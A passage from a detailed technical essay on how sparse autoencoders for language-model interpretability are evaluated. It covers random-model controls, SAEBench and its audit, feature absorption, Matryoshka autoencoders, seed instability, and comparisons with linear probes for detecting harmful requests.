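If a high rating shows that a dictionary has found what a model learned, a dictionary trained on a model that has learned nothing should get a low one. Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK dictionaries on each trained model and on three random versions of it: one from before training began, one with all its weights replaced by random numbers, and one with random weights except in the layers that convert tokens to and from activations. As a control, they also ran the trained model on noise,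 with a new random vector for every occurrence of a token.

In the largest model, the fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while those for the control stayed close to chance. Explained variance was also much closer between the trained and random versions than between either and the control. In the smallest models, ratings differed between the trained and random versions, which fits the clear difference Bricken and colleagues saw when they shuffled the weights of their one-layer model. The gap narrowed as models grew, so the 2023 check on a tiny model gave false reassurance about the larger ones that followed.

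The latents themselves were not equally interesting. Those from random models mostly fired on one token or a handful. One responded to "Stark" in the name of a town, the name of a lighting company and the name of the superhero Tony Stark. Such a latent can be easy to explain, which is why it rates well. To measure this, Heap and colleagues computed how widely each latent's activity spreads over different tokens:

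entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

where each p is one token's share of the latent's total activity. A latent that fires on a single token has an entropy of zero. In trained models the entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers hold more abstract concepts. In random models it was generally lower and did not rise in this way. The ordinary ratings missed this difference.

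One possible explanation is that text is already sparse before a model processes it. Suppose a token's activation is a sum of feature directions, a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … Multiplying it by a random matrix W gives a₁(Wf₁) + a₂(Wf₂) + …, which keeps the strengths and changes only the directions, so a dictionary can still find the features. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks make their inputs sparser, and left open which effect matters more. They said autoencoders may well capture real learned features in trained models, but that a high average rating cannot show this.

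### Partly random dictionaries

Korznikov and colleagues left the language model unchanged and made three versions of each autoencoder with some parts held at or near random values. In the first, the dictionary directions stayed random while the encoder was trained normally. In the second, the directions could move only within about 37 degrees of a random starting point (a cosine of at least 0.8). In the third, the encoder rows stayed random and only the thresholds and dictionary directions were trained. The table gives results for BatchTopK on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, with about 160 latents active per token.

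| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near a random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Probing here means finding the single latent that best predicts a property, such as a text's language, and measuring how accurately it does so. Causal editing means changing one fact in the model, such as which country Paris is in, without changing others. A weakened dictionary scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for a trained one.

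Korznikov and colleagues somewhat overstate their result when they conclude that the handicapped dictionaries "match" trained ones. Their headline figures use whichever handicapped version did best on each score, so 0.69 on probing and 0.73 on editing come from different dictionaries. Over three training runs, the trained dictionaries were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

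The handicaps are also milder than they sound. Interpretability ratings and probing depend on when a latent fires, which the encoder controls, and in two of the three versions the encoder was free to learn. A direction kept within 37 degrees of its random start (a cosine of at least 0.8) can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with almost any feature, whereas two random directions in this model typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which lowers the reachable cosine with a feature to about 0.3. Probing fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and editing from 0.73 to 0.68, so the directions' freedom to move explains some of their result but probably not most of it.

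The result for the version with a random encoder is the hardest to dismiss, because its latents fire according to random directions, yet about 30% of them scored above 0.7 for interpretability on a test where guessing gives 0.5. With tens of thousands of latents, some will match almost any concept by chance.

Handicapped TopK dictionaries also scored close to trained ones on the real model. Korznikov and colleagues infer that TopK's success on artificial data does not carry over to real models. Their evidence doesn't settle this, because scores that barely differ between trained and random dictionaries cannot show whether TopK found the features.

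### SAEBench, an attempted repair

By the time of these tests, other researchers were trying to replace the narrow set of scores with a broader one. In March 2025, Karvonen and colleagues published SAEBench, which has eight scores. They include loss recovered, automated interpretability, sparse probing and the causal editing test, called RAVEL. Another score tracks feature absorption, a fault in which a specific latent takes over some of a general latent's examples. The unlearning score measures how well suppressing latents removes dangerous biology knowledge from a model without harming its other knowledge.

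The last two scores begin with classifiers trained on activations. For spurious correlation removal, researchers train a profession classifier on biased data so that it also relies on gender, then delete the latents for gender. The score measures how much the classifier improves. For targeted probe perturbation, they delete the latents for one class and check whether only the classifier for that class gets worse.

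Karvonen and colleagues ran the benchmark on more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs. Autoencoders that reconstructed activations better did not reliably do better on the other scores. The Matryoshka design, which learns nested dictionaries from coarse to fine, reconstructed activations somewhat worse than TopK but came first on five of the eight scores. Larger dictionaries improved loss recovered and interpretability ratings but made most designs worse at isolating concepts. A team that looked only at the usual scores would have missed both patterns.

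SAEBench was a real improvement, though most of its scores were still proxies. Its unlearning task comes closest to a practical one. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledged that simpler methods outperform autoencoders on several of the benchmark's tasks, and kept those tasks to cover a wide range of criteria.

### An audit of the benchmark

In May 2026, a SAEBench co-author tested whether the benchmark could reliably distinguish better dictionaries from worse ones. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six scores, including a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five.

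He first ran each score five times on the same dictionary with different random seeds to find how large a difference between two single runs must be to be meaningful. He then trained 35 autoencoders on artificial data with 16,384 known features and checked whether dictionaries closer to the true features scored higher.

| Score | Average on one dictionary | Smallest reliable difference | Correlation with closeness to true features |
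|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, 113 datasets, one latent | 0.763 | 0.004 | Not reported separately |
| Probing, 5 datasets, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 | 0.48 to 0.70 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 | Needs real text |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.004 | Needs a real model |
| Correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 | 0.65 |
| Correlation removal, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.086 | −0.64 |

On spurious correlation removal, better dictionaries tended to score lower when 500 latents were deleted. Even when only the standard ten were deleted, a perfect dictionary that Chanin built from the true features ranked below 11 of the 35 trained ones. Targeted probe perturbation had essentially no correlation with true quality at its standard setting. With 500 latents deleted, both scores fell as training went on. Chanin advises researchers to stop using these two scores, which were among the five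 on which Matryoshka had come first.

Chanin also compared four Matryoshka variants that differed in one setting, training each three times. Designers make similar choices in practice. Only 7 of 34 measurements distinguished the variants: four measures of reconstruction, the larger probing test with one and with five latents, and RAVEL's combined score. On many of the others, the best-scoring variant changed with each training run. Researchers who ran the benchmark once and adopted the best variant would often have based their choice on noise.

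The larger probing test was the most reliable of the six. Its two main design choices, which Chanin suggests other scores could copy, are many more datasets and a penalty on complicated probes. The strength of the penalty is chosen by cross-validation, which means checking the probes on data held back from training. Automated interpretability, one of the most widely used scores, gave fairly steady results, but Chanin could not check it against known features because artificial activations have no text to explain.

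### The value of a necessary condition

Defenders of the scores can accept most of this criticism. Karvonen and colleagues call the curve of reconstruction against sparsity "necessary but not sufficient" for judging autoencoders. A dictionary that rebuilds activations badly has lost information, and a latent that nobody can explain can't be given a useful label. Low scores can rule out bad dictionaries quickly and with little effort, even if high scores don't prove much.

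Good evidence supports this defence. Reconstruction error distinguished between similar dictionaries better than any other measure in Chanin's audit. Korznikov and colleagues got the following results with 20 active latents on a second set of artificial data, which had more realistic relations between features.

| Design | Explained variance | Average similarity to true features |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.90 | 0.64 |
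| JumpReLU | 0.84 | 0.44 |
| BatchTopK | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Matryoshka | 0.77 | 0.31 |

The two columns rank the designs in the same order, so a researcher who chose the design with the highest explained variance would have chosen correctly, even though a score of 0.80 would have been poor evidence that BatchTopK had found the features. Explained variance would not have helped the researcher choose on the first dataset, where all four designs scored about the same.

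The defence supports using the scores as a minimum standard. It is a weaker argument for continuing to raise the scores after dictionaries had passed any reasonable minimum, as many researchers did. Smith and colleagues later advised the field to do much less of this and to study the faults that limit dictionaries in practical tasks.

Whether these conditions are necessary also depends on what the dictionary is for. A complete list of a model's concepts requires nearly perfect reconstruction, but a researcher looking for a single surprising latent can find it in a dictionary that leaves out a third of the variance. That researcher would learn little from any of these scores about the chance of finding one.

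## When each fault was reported and how far adoption had gone

Between 2023 and 2025, researchers found several faults that the usual scores barely showed. Some were public before the large dictionaries of mid-2024 came out, but most of the detailed evidence came later. The table dates each fault by a notable report, not always the first, and shows how far adoption had gone by then.

| Date | Fault | Stage of adoption |
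|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Broad latents split into narrower ones in larger dictionaries | Dictionaries only for models of up to 410 million parameters |
| March 2024 | Reconstruction errors disturb the model more than random errors of the same size | Free dictionaries for GPT-2 Small; Google DeepMind working on larger models |
| May to July 2024 | Latents miss some examples of their concept | Dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Gemma 2 |
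| September 2024 | Specific latents absorb cases that belong to general ones | Gemma Scope free since 31 July; forum posts at their peak |
| October 2024 | Much of the unexplained error follows a simple pattern | Llama Scope released the same month |
| January 2025 | A different random seed gives different latents | Forum posts at less than half their peak |
| February 2025 (forum posts in 2024) | Latents decompose further, and no dictionary size gives a definitive set | A month before Google DeepMind's negative results |
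| March 2025 | Some latents fire on a large share of tokens | Google DeepMind moves most of its effort elsewhere |
| September 2025 | Sensitivity, measured on thousands of latents, falls as dictionaries grow | Few forum posts, but more academic papers than in 2024 |

### Splitting and absorption

Training rewards an autoencoder for describing each activation with few active latents or with low total latent strength. The sparsest description can differ from the one the model uses, and this mismatch can cause splitting, absorption and composition.

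Splitting is the mildest of these faults. Where a small dictionary has one latent for punctuation, a larger one can have separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks, each with a direction that includes "punctuation". A comma then needs only one active latent, instead of one for punctuation and another for commas. Bricken and colleagues saw splitting in 2023, when their single base64 latent became three in a larger dictionary. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) explain in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* that a larger dictionary may therefore lack a latent for punctuation in general, even if the model uses that concept.

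Absorption is more serious because the general latent remains in the dictionary and looks reliable. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" as the direction (1, 0) and everything else about the word "short" as (0, 1). The activation for "short" is then (1, 1), and the activation for "sun" is (1, 0) if we ignore its other meanings. Dictionary A contains the model's own two directions. Dictionary B keeps (1, 0) but replaces (0, 1) with (0.71, 0.71), which is halfway between the model's two directions.

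| Word | Activation | Strengths in dictionary A | Strengths in dictionary B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sun" | (1, 0) | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| "short" | (1, 1) | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1.41 |

Both dictionaries rebuild both activations perfectly, but on "short", A uses two latents with a total strength of 2, and B uses one with a strength of 1.41. B therefore has the lower loss whether the penalty is on the number of active latents or on their total strength. Its encoder is also easy to learn, because a row of (1, −1) gives the first latent a strength of 1 on "sun" and 0 on "short". The autoencoder ends up with a latent for words that start with S, except "short".

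This only works because "short" always starts with S. If the two concepts could occur separately, B's second direction would add "starts with S" where it did not belong. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) tested this on artificial data with four features and four latents. The autoencoder recovered all four features when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one feature occurred only with another. The paper also proved that absorption lowers the loss in that situation.

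To look for absorption in a real model, they needed a concept whose correct label they knew for every token, so they chose the first letter of a word. Gemma 2 2B can complete prompts such as "dog has the first letter:". For each letter, they trained a linear probe on the model's activations and found the latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's.

In one Gemma Scope dictionary, the latent for words starting with S had an F1 score of 0.81. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of firings that are correct with the share of true cases caught. But this latent did not fire on "short", where a latent for that word fired instead. The "short" latent's direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the S latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly. It therefore added about as much "starts with S" to the activation as the S latent normally would.

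Setting the "short" latent to zero reduced the model's preference for the answer S far more than zeroing any other latent. The effect was no longer significant when the researchers first removed the part of the "short" latent's direction that lay along the probe. The model was therefore relying on first-letter information that the dictionary had encoded in the latent labeled "short".

Chanin and colleagues defined a rate for this fault:

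absorption rate = (tokens on which absorption occurs) / (tokens that the probe classifies correctly)

They counted a token only if all the letter's own latents were inactive and a single other latent clearly supplied the missing information, so the true rate is probably higher. They found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries. Bussmann and colleagues later measured a rate of 0.49 for a BatchTopK dictionary with 65,536 latents, about 40 of them active per token.

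Someone who checks a latent by reading the text it fires on will not notice absorption, because that text doesn't include the cases where the latent should have fired but didn't.

### Composition and the search for a definitive set

Absorption requires one concept to imply another, but composition can join independent concepts. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, uses two of them to describe a blue square. With nine latents, one for each combination, it would use only one, so the sparsity penalty favours the larger dictionary even if the model treats colour and shape separately.

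In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) looked for such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions in a GPT-2 dictionary. The second autoencoder had 2,304 latents, with about four active per direction on average. It split the direction for Albert Einstein into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. When GPT-4o-mini was given descriptions of a direction's parts and had to pick that direction out of five, it was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

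The parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. An interpretable breakdown also doesn't prove that a latent is an artefact. A model could represent Einstein as a separate concept whose direction lies close to those for science and Germany because the concepts are related. The result does show that many latents are not the smallest meaningful units a dictionary can find.

Smaller dictionaries, the obvious remedy, leave out information. Leask and colleagues showed this by adding latents from a larger dictionary to a smaller one, one at a time. A latent that lowers the reconstruction error carries information the smaller dictionary lacked, while one that raises the error duplicates information already there. In a GPT-2 dictionary of 1,536 latents, 657 had no close match in a dictionary of 768. One of the 657 responded to the phrase "make sure", and the smaller dictionary reconstructed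 activations considerably worse on text containing that phrase. Both methods had already appeared in forum posts in 2024, this one in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*.

Small dictionaries are therefore incomplete, and large ones contain combinations of features. Leask and colleagues concluded that no single size was likely to give a canonical set, one that is unique, complete and made of indivisible parts. They studied only two models and no dictionaries with millions of latents. They still thought dictionaries could be useful and advised researchers to choose a size to suit the task.

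### Matryoshka autoencoders

The most successful repair for these faults takes its name from Russian nesting dolls. In the main version that Bussmann and colleagues tested, the first 2,048 latents must reconstruct the activation on their own, then the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536. Training adds up the errors of these five reconstructions:

loss = ‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂₅‖²

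It also uses the extra term for dead latents that Gao and colleagues introduced.

The example of "short" shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose the "starts with S" latent belongs to the smallest dictionary and the "short" latent only to a larger one. The smallest dictionary then has to reconstruct (1, 1) with the first latent alone. The squared error is 1 if that latent fires at strength 1, and 2 if it doesn't fire. Failing to fire on "short" therefore adds 1 to the loss, whereas it would add nothing in an ordinary autoencoder.

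The table compares the two designs on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, with about 40 active latents per token.

| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Latents in the Matryoshka dictionary also overlapped less in direction, a sign of less composition. However, reconstruction was slightly worse and training took about 50% longer. The fall in absorption is too large to dismiss as noise, and it came from a simple change to the loss. This suggests that the usual training method caused absorption, and that researchers could reduce it without abandoning sparse autoencoders.

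However, this protection applies only between latents in different groups. If a rare general concept and an even rarer special case of it both end up among the last 34,816 latents, nothing in the loss stops one from absorbing the other. Matryoshka was also among the designs that missed most of the true features in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nesting does not guarantee that separate training runs find the same latents.

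### What the reconstruction leaves out

Squared error treats every direction in activation space alike, but the model is more sensitive to some than to others. In February, *Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders* (Anders, 2024) argued that researchers should run models on reconstructed activations and test them on established benchmarks to see which abilities suffered.

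A month later, Wes Gurnee found a more worrying pattern in GPT-2 Small. He replaced activations with either their reconstructions or random points at the same distance from the originals, then measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. In the residual stream, the reconstructions changed them 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did. If the reconstruction errors had been random, the two changes should have been about equal, so the result suggested that dictionaries were systematically losing something the model used.

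Part of the gap arose because the comparison used random errors, which do unusually little harm because most random directions in a high-dimensional space barely affect the model's predictions. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) repeated the test with errors that follow the way real activations vary, for example by moving an activation towards one from another text. These errors generally changed the predictions by amounts closer to those the reconstructions caused. Results varied by layer, and at layer 6 one kind of error had nearly the same effect as the reconstructions. Lee and Heimersheim concluded that the reconstruction errors were "no longer pathologically high". But an error is not negligible if it does as much damage as moving an activation towards one from an unrelated text.

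Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the reconstruction error in Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. They tried to predict the error on each token with a linear formula applied to the original activation. The formula explained 70 to 95% of the variance in the error's size in most layers. It explained 15 to 72% of the variance in the full error, which includes direction, and often about half. They also found that large and small dictionaries mostly had large errors on the same tokens.

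A predictable error means the dictionary consistently leaves out certain directions. This follows from the training objective, which favors including a direction only if the error it removes outweighs the penalty for the extra activity. As dictionaries grew, the linearly predictable part of the error shrank, which fits the idea that it contains features they have not yet learned. In the middle layers, the rest of the error stayed about the same size at a given sparsity. If this trend continues, larger dictionaries will not remove it. Gao and colleagues had inferred a similar floor from their formula for GPT-4 in June 2024, and this work described the remaining error in more detail.

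Researchers tried several repairs. In May 2024, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* proposed training dictionaries to preserve the model's output as well as, or instead of, its activations. Engels and colleagues used a stronger algorithm to choose the latents' strengths, but this barely reduced the unpredictable part of the error. Using dictionaries from earlier layers reduced it more. In *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby trained a dictionary only on medical text, so that it could use its latents for medical concepts, and reported better reconstruction. Training on a single subject is helpful for a medical model, but less helpful for an auditor who doesn't know which subject to choose.

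### Different seeds, different latents

Training a sparse autoencoder starts from random weights, and the loss has many local minima, solutions that no small change can improve. Two runs on the same data can therefore produce different dictionaries. If dictionaries listed a model's true concepts, the starting weights should hardly affect the result.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of dictionaries that differed only in the random seed. They then matched latents as follows:

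1. Pair each latent in one dictionary with exactly one in the other, so that the average cosine between paired encoder directions is as high as possible.
2. Do the same with the dictionary directions.
3. Count a latent as shared if both steps give it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 each time.

Dictionaries of 32,768 latents trained on the small model Pythia 160M shared 42% of their latents, while dictionaries of 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Even among nine dictionaries trained on the Pythia model, about 35% of the latents in each had no match in any of the others.

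Many unmatched latents were hard to explain, but some were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation predicted well when it fired. The most similar latent in the other dictionary had a cosine similarity of 0.10 and did something unrelated. An auditor with only one of the two dictionaries could therefore miss a concept found in the other.

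This result contradicted earlier findings. In May 2024, "Identifying Functionally Important Features" had reported that its training was robust across two seeds, and other work on GPT-2 had found that more than 90% of latents were shared. Those studies used smaller dictionaries and the older ReLU design. Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU dictionaries agreed more than TopK ones, and that agreement fell as dictionaries grew. Newer designs and larger sizes had therefore made this fault worse while improving reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose also learned from Google DeepMind that every Gemma Scope dictionary had started from the same seed. Any similarity researchers found between latents in neighbouring layers may therefore be partly due to the shared seed.

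Later work makes the instability look less damaging. According to *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, a dictionary for a small arithmetic model stopped improving its reconstruction by the 20th pass through the data, while agreement between seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 passes. Some disagreement may therefore come from stopping training too early. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that the latents that reappear across seeds carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while the unstable ones mostly respond to rare, superficial patterns in text. Separate runs also tend to find the same small region of activation space and divide it differently. The instability therefore matters less to a researcher who wants the main contents of an activation, but one looking for a rare concept still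 cannot rely on a single run.

### Latents that fire too rarely or too often

Absorption is one reason a latent can have poor sensitivity, meaning that it fails to activate on text similar to the text that activates it. The loss does not require a latent to activate on every example of a concept, as long as other latents can compensate in the reconstruction.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how reliably a latent fires on text similar to the passages that activate it. Their method didn't rely on labels, which might be wrong. They showed GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages on which a latent fired, asked for ten similar ones, and counted how many activated the latent. In a Gemma Scope dictionary with a million latents, 1,347 of the latents tested had high interpretability ratings. Of these, 82 fired on at most half of the new passages, including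 23 that fired on at most a fifth.

That is only 6%, so most clear latents passed. But the test left out latents that fired too rarely to supply 15 examples, and those that often failed to fire on shortened versions of their own examples. In dictionaries of this size, these two filters removed 79% of latents, and sensitivity could well be worse among them. The new passages were a fair test, since human judges rated 79% of those that failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of passages that did activate it. Across seven designs, average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew, while reconstruction and interpretability ratings usually improve with size.

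Other latents fire so often that they seem to carry little information. In October 2024, He and colleagues were trying to keep the share of latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens below 2% in each Llama Scope dictionary. Smith and colleagues explained in March 2025 that an ordinary L0 penalty allows such frequent firing. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) found that typically 0.02 to 0.04% of latents fired more than 90% of the time, though the share was 10% in the worst dictionary. In a dictionary of 65,000 latents, the typical share is 13 to 26 latents, which could be a large part of those active on any given token.

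Researchers disagree about whether frequently active latents are a fault. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun and Stolfo (2025) linked many of them to information a model constantly needs to track, such as position in the text or part of speech. When they removed the directions these latents covered from the activations and trained new dictionaries, fewer frequent latents appeared. This suggests that the activations contain signals that are almost always on. If so, a penalty on frequent latents can reduce their number without making the dictionary more faithful to the model.

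### What researchers knew by mid-2024

When Anthropic published its Claude dictionaries in May 2024, splitting had been public for seven months and Gurnee's result for two. Signs of the later findings had also appeared. In December 2022 Conjecture had seen dictionaries of different sizes learn different directions. Leask and colleagues credit Bricken and colleagues, among others, with predicting composition. The Arabic latent of 2023, which missed some instances of the prefix "al-" while another latent fired, looks very much like absorption, which was named a year later.

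This evidence gave researchers no strong reason to stop, because splitting looked like the finer detail that larger dictionaries were supposed to provide, and reconstruction errors looked like something better training would reduce. But it did make it doubtful that the dictionaries were complete. It also gave researchers good reason to check how often latents missed their concepts, and reports between May and July 2024 noted such misses.

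Some later findings depended on the large releases. Engels and colleagues needed dictionaries of many sizes to see which errors remained as size increased, and Tian and colleagues needed very large ones to show how far sensitivity falls. Discovering absorption did not require the releases. Chanin and colleagues used Gemma Scope to show how common it was, but anyone could have run their four-feature test in 2023. Leask and colleagues did most of their work on GPT-2, and Paulo and Belrose found strong seed dependence in a model with 160 million parameters. These last three projects mainly needed someone to ask the question, although free dictionaries and a larger research community made that more likely.

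Practice changed at very different speeds. Developers responded to splitting by offering autoencoders in several sizes for users to choose from, as Google DeepMind did with Gemma Scope nine months after the first report. Absorption had the quickest effect. By March 2025, six months after it was first reported, SAEBench included a score for it, and the Matryoshka paper appeared that same month. Poor sensitivity had no dedicated large-scale measure until more than a year after it was reported, and the unexplained error still had only partial fixes in 2025.

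In January 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by 29 researchers, listed the weak theoretical foundations of methods for splitting up networks among the field's open problems. Two months later, Smith and colleagues wrote that they were pessimistic about resolving all the flaws, though they called Matryoshka autoencoders an optimistic sign. In a discussion of that report, a team member gave composition, absorption, missing features, low sensitivity and failures on practical tasks as some of the reasons for becoming less enthusiastic.

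Seed dependence took longer to affect practice. In 2026, *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* still examined how to measure agreement between runs properly, including how much agreement would arise between random dictionaries. Gemma Scope users cannot check for the problem with the released files alone, because all the dictionaries share one seed.

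## Tests against simpler methods

Absorption, missing concepts and the other faults would matter little if dictionaries still outperformed other tools on practical tasks. Between October 2024 and March 2025, several teams compared them at detecting properties of text, steering models and removing knowledge from models. The dictionaries usually did worse, though the margins varied widely, and later work has narrowed the gap in steering.

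### Detecting harmful requests

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested sparse autoencoders on detecting harmful intent because they could measure success objectively, other people cared about the task, and they thought the autoencoders might have an advantage. A linear probe weighs every number in an activation, so it can pick up accidental patterns in its training examples. The team expected a probe that used only a few latents to rely on the concepts that mattered, and so to work better out of distribution, on data unlike its training examples.

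The experiment on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B went as follows:

1. Take harmful requests from one public dataset and harmless ones from another.
2. Add jailbreaks, texts meant to get round a model's safety training, to some of the harmful requests. Make some harmful-looking requests innocuous by changing the task, for example by asking only how many words the text contains.
3. Train probes on 4,046 examples, using activations from layer 20, and keep 1,014 for validation.
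4. Test the probes on 3,850 examples from other datasets, with two jailbreaks and two innocuous tasks that did not appear in training.

The metric was AUROC, the probability that a random harmful example gets a higher score than a random harmless one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. The linear probe reached 1.0 on the training and validation examples and about 0.999 out of distribution.

The best single latent could not fit even the training examples. A probe with about 20 latents fit them and was nearly perfect on new examples of the same kind. But it did worse than the linear probe out of distribution, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

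Google DeepMind had trained its dictionaries for the chat model on ordinary text formatted as user prompts, without any of the model's own conversations, which might have weakened their results. To make the test fair, the team trained new dictionaries on chat data and also fine-tuned the old ones on it. Both approaches improved the results by about the same amount, but neither matched the linear probe. Adding the probes' training prompts to the fine-tuning data made no significant difference.

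The size of the remaining gap is less clear. In the summary of its report, the team describes the few-latent probes as distinctly worse out of distribution and says that fine-tuned dictionaries closed only about half the gap, but in the detailed results it says that using five or more latents largely closes it. The clearest numbers come from a linear probe that the team trained on the dictionary's reconstruction instead of the original activation. Its AUROC was only 0.002 lower than the ordinary probe's on familiar kinds of examples, but 0.048 lower out of distribution, or 0.039 lower with a fine-tuned dictionary. Without fine-tuning, the reconstruction probe ranked about one pair in 20 wrongly out of distribution, compared with about one in 1,000 for the ordinary probe.

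The linear probes did so well that the experiment could show that dictionaries were worse, but had almost no room to show that they were better. Smith and colleagues also mention work by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which linear probes did better than sparse autoencoders at detecting deceptive behaviour.

### Many datasets and difficult conditions

A month earlier, Kantamneni and colleagues had published a broader test on 113 datasets. The tasks included recognising front-page headlines and deciding whether one statement follows from another. For each task, they found the 16 or 128 latents whose average strength differed most between positive and negative examples, and trained a simple classifier on them.

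"Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?" compared methods using a rule it called the "quiver of arrows". For each dataset, the researchers picked the baseline that did best on validation data and recorded its score on separate test data. They then repeated the process with autoencoder probes among the candidates. The difference between the two scores measures how much a practitioner would gain from having the autoencoder probes available. The researchers did not pick winners by test score because that would have favoured methods that scored well by chance.

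With plenty of balanced data, the rule picked an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. The researchers had expected no advantage, because an autoencoder loses information and an ordinary probe already works well with enough examples. They hoped for better results under four harder conditions.

| Condition | Test | Result for autoencoder probes |
|---|---|---|
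| Little data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful improvement |
| Unequal classes | 5 to 95% positive examples | No meaningful improvement |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of the labels flipped | No meaningful improvement |
| Changed test data | Eight datasets with translated or altered text | Often worse than logistic regression |

A latent can fail to respond in cases its label seems to cover. One latent, labelled as responding to mentions of living rooms, recognised the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, its AUROC fell to 0.64 because it did not fire on the French phrase.

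Two of the researchers, Subhash Kantamneni and Joshua Engels, wrote in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that they had really wanted sparse autoencoders to beat simpler methods, but promising results repeatedly disappeared once they found a stronger baseline. Across eight autoencoder designs released between October 2023 and December 2024, newer designs produced slightly better probing results, but the trend was not statistically significant.

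### Anthropic's slight advantage

Results from an earlier study, *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (October 2024), had slightly favoured dictionaries. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues used a small model and Claude 3 Sonnet to train classifiers to recognise harmful prompts about biological weapons, and they included extra biology text in the dictionaries' training data. Classifiers built on latents did as well as or slightly better than those built on raw activations on synthetic test prompts, but slightly worse on prompts written by people.

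The advantage depended on max-pooling, or taking each latent's highest strength anywhere in the prompt. This makes sense for latents, because a dangerous phrase may appear well before the last token. The researchers also max-pooled the baseline, taking the highest value of each number in the activation. But a single number in an activation rarely has meaning on its own, so its maximum is not very informative.

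Kantamneni and colleagues therefore built a stronger baseline that learns which tokens matter:

score = w₁(x₁·v) + w₂(x₂·v) + … , with each weight wₜ proportional to exp(xₜ·q)

Here xₜ is the activation on token t. Training sets v, which detects the property, and q, which determines how much each token counts. On 60 of Kantamneni and colleagues' datasets, max-pooled latents beat the ordinary last-token baselines 19.6% of the time, up from 2.2% for latents on the last token alone. With the new baseline included, the share fell to 8.7%. A weak baseline probably explains much of the advantage Anthropic reported, though Kantamneni and colleagues could not check this without Anthropic's data.

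Another of Anthropic's results is stronger evidence for latents. On prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew, or encoded in base64, the latent classifier had an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for raw activations. This is the opposite of the result for the living-room latent. The dictionary was trained on data that was 90% biology text, so it may have contained better latents for this subject than a general dictionary would. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues presented all these results as preliminary, and recommended raw activations where performance mattered more than the benefits of latents.

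### Steering on AxBench

In January 2025, Wu and colleagues tested both detection and steering on AxBench. In the steering test, the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B had to follow ordinary instructions while working a given concept into their answers. Another language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The three ratings were combined as

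score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer rated 2, 1 and 2 scores 1.5, and any rating of 0 makes the score 0. A method therefore gains nothing by steering the model so strongly that it mentions the concept but ignores the user.

The baselines included LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights, and a prompt written by a language model. Difference in means, which Anthropic had already tried on Claude, subtracts one average of activations from another. The team's own method, ReFT-r1, learns a single direction for both detection and steering. The table gives averages over two layers of each model.

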